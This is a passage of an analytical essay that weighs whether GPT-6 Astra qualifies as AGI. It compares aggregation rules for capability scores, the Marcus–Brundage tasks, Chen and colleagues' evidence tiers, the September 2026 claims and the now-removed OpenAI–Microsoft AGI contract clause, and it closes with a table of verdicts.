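The geometric mean reflects the missing memory but exaggerates small changes near zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but only after replacing the zero with a tiny positive number so that the result would not be zero. If that number had been a million times smaller, the result would have been 4.

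Fourati prefers to average the results from a range of means, from the ordinary mean to one stricter than the geometric mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports this by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests do not share a scale. GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8 per cent on those puzzles, but that score does not measure its memory.

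A perfect profile gets the same verdict under all these rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100. But they say that 100 represents mastery of every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. A standard that ordinary educated people could meet needs a lower pass mark, and the choice of rule can then change the verdict. With a pass mark of 90, the system without storage passes on the ordinary average but fails under the other two rules. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

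Requiring a minimum in every domain seems closer to the meaning of "general" than any average. But it makes the verdict more sensitive to measurement errors. If a system is good enough in all ten domains and each test has a 95 per cent chance of detecting this, the system will pass all ten only 60 per cent of the time. The verdict also depends on how finely the tester divides the domains. GPT-5's seven marks for reasoning include a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". If the minimum applies to each narrow ability, GPT-5 fails on reasoning as well as memory.

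The verdict for current models under such a rule may depend entirely on whether saved notes count as memory. A model with fixed weights scores zero for storage without notes, but might pass with them.

### Equal or unequal weights

Reynolds objects that equal weights are not neutral, because they imply that speed matters as much as the ability to retain anything. He proposes weighting each ability mostly by how closely it is tied to *g* in people, and partly by how many other abilities depend on it. His sample weights range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed.

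These weights make the problem with memory worse. Storage gets only 7 per cent, so GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 64, and a system with no storage but perfect scores elsewhere gets 93. This is probably because correlations with *g* describe differences among people, nearly all of whom can form new memories. The correlations reveal little about what happens when an ability is missing altogether. Similarly, footballers need a heart to play, but having one doesn't predict who will play well because they all have one.

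Reynolds recognises that his human data are a stopgap. He would like researchers to weaken one ability of a machine at a time and measure how much the others decline, an experiment they could not ethically do on people. Until someone does this, there is a good practical case for equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, while accepting that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are also hard to rig, since a company cannot raise its score by arguing that its model's best abilities should count most.

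Reynolds recommends reporting both totals and treating a difference of more than ten points as a sign of an uneven profile. GPT-5's totals differ by only seven points, although its domain scores range from zero to full marks. Changing the weights can change how much a weakness counts, but only a minimum score can stop other strengths from offsetting it.

### Eight of ten tasks

Another approach is to count achievements. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they were:

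1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
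7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Convert any mathematical proof written in words into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage specified that success at eight or more of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Only seven of the tasks don't call for prize-winning work, so a system has to produce at least one masterpiece or great discovery to pass, which almost no human could do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also notes that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition before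 turning to these tasks.

The complaint is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary person. A system that passed would have a very strong claim to being AGI, but a system might fail and still have abilities as broad as a person's. The rule also leaves out physical work, although Marcus's earlier list of five tasks included cooking.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra had at least made progress on the fourth by learning dozens of unfamiliar games, though these were much smaller than commercial video games. Some evidence on the tenth came within days, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into a form that a computer could check. That is one very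 hard proof, while the task requires a system that can convert any proof.

### Rising tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues reached a positive verdict in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence, yet nobody is perfect or good at everything, so they argue that a machine need not be either. They also argue that it need not work like a brain or surpass human beings.

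As Johnson explains, they assess the evidence in three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

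They argue that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so asking more of a machine would be unfair.

Critics object that models act only when asked. Chen and colleagues accept this but reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that the oracle example does not settle the matter, because it is still plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. Astra's games provide some evidence on this point, because Astra had to work out the goal of each game, although someone else had already decided that it should play and try to win.

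Another dispute concerns false statements. Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites a supporting experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident answers. A count of correct answers would miss this difference in judgement, though the experiment tested models older than Astra.

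Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which benchmarks measure badly because developers can train models to do well on them. They are right about the benchmarks, but some of their other evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity growth depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also dismiss AI's mathematical proofs as fast searches through known techniques, but human mathematicians rely heavily on known techniques too, and AI has since helped to prove much harder results.

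Other critics reject how Chen and colleagues frame the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

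Another problem with the tiers is that failures hardly affect a system's placement. A system moves up by succeeding at harder things, and no weakness moves it back down, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would not change its tier. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, provides a possible defence. He compares language models to patients with neurological disorders, some of whom cannot recall earlier conversations, and does not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right for a patient with one such deficit. But a person with amnesia, poor vision and little idea of the limits of their own knowledge would no longer be a clear example of human breadth, even if they had won an olympiad medal.

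### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* recounts that Greg Brockman, at a press briefing before the launch, admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this model as the first AGI. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important, because it could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed.

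Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on the subject, published its review on 10 September. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test and the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks.

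Much of this evidence was missing. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the review could cite only results from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test by creating something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. That test suited programs written by hand, but nobody can trace a language model's poem through billions of weights, so almost any poem might now pass. Several other proposed dimensions of intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra, according to the review.

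Astra's available results were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. It scored between 41 and 60 per cent on AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, which test models as agents. Without human scores for comparison, these percentages cannot show whether Astra works at a human level, but they suggest that its mathematics was far more dependable than the computer work Brockman had emphasised.

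The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. A more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised it. A company that has one model that proves theorems and another that fills in forms may not have a single model that can do both.

The verdict also depends on how reliable the system must be. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if 80 per cent was required. Employers who require different success rates could therefore disagree about whether Astra can do a day's work alone.

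Researchers were mostly sceptical. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right, but that would refute only the claim that Astra can do everything people can. A definition like Chen and colleagues', which requires a system to do only "almost all" human cognitive tasks, allows some strange failures.

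Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said Astra had not reached AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. That seems a better reason to withhold a verdict than to say no. Marcus called Astra a genuine advance but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, since human-level ability roughly means matching a capable researcher at his own work. The second is more serious if AGI has to include creativity.

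People disagree about what counts as AGI, and a better machine would not settle that. Some thought the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. This weakens 虎嗅网's argument that the dispute shows AGI has not arrived, since people would stop arguing if it had.

### AGI as a contract term

A reporter at the September briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to 虎嗅网, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. For years, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had made such a declaration.

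*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the clause changed. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter, which used the standard of "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and the definition was too vague to settle a dispute between them.

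Under a later agreement, which the press reported in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but forecasts of what a system could earn are open to dispute. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

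In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to choose among the definitions and rules that other researchers disagree about.

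The companies removed the problem in April 2026 by replacing the AGI condition with fixed dates. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will continue to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, subject to a cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports.

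Under the current agreement, nobody has to decide whether AGI has been achieved, so Brockman could speak of the AGI era without triggering an expert review or a dispute with Microsoft. Anyone who writes AGI into a new contract or law would need to specify the definition, the tests, the tools the system may use, the pass mark and the judges, or choose a date instead, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

### Verdicts on Astra

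Later models have filled few of the gaps in the evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 adds little evidence. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence for Chen and colleagues' highest tier, but neither result involves long-term memory or physical work.

The table gives a verdict on GPT-6 Astra under each definition or rule. "Untested" means that there is no known direct result for Astra.

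| Definition or rule | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | They thought the chatbots of 2023 already qualified | Passes |
| First two tiers: Chen and colleagues | They thought earlier models had already reached both | Passes |
| Superhuman tier: Chen and colleagues | A different OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof | Not shown |
| Full marks in ten domains: Hendrycks and colleagues | Without notes, fixed weights mean zero for storage | Fails without notes; untested with them |
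| Above the human median in every faculty: Burnell and colleagues | No profile from their protocol | Untested |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people: ARC Prize | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of game levels, but only one kind of skill | Not shown |
| Most economically valuable work: OpenAI's charter | 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench; no comparison with workers across the economy | Not shown |
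| Eight of ten tasks: Marcus and Brundage | Partial evidence on two | Not met |
| Imitation game: Turing | Results only from earlier GPT models | Untested |
| Coffee test | No trial of a robot under Astra's control | Untested |
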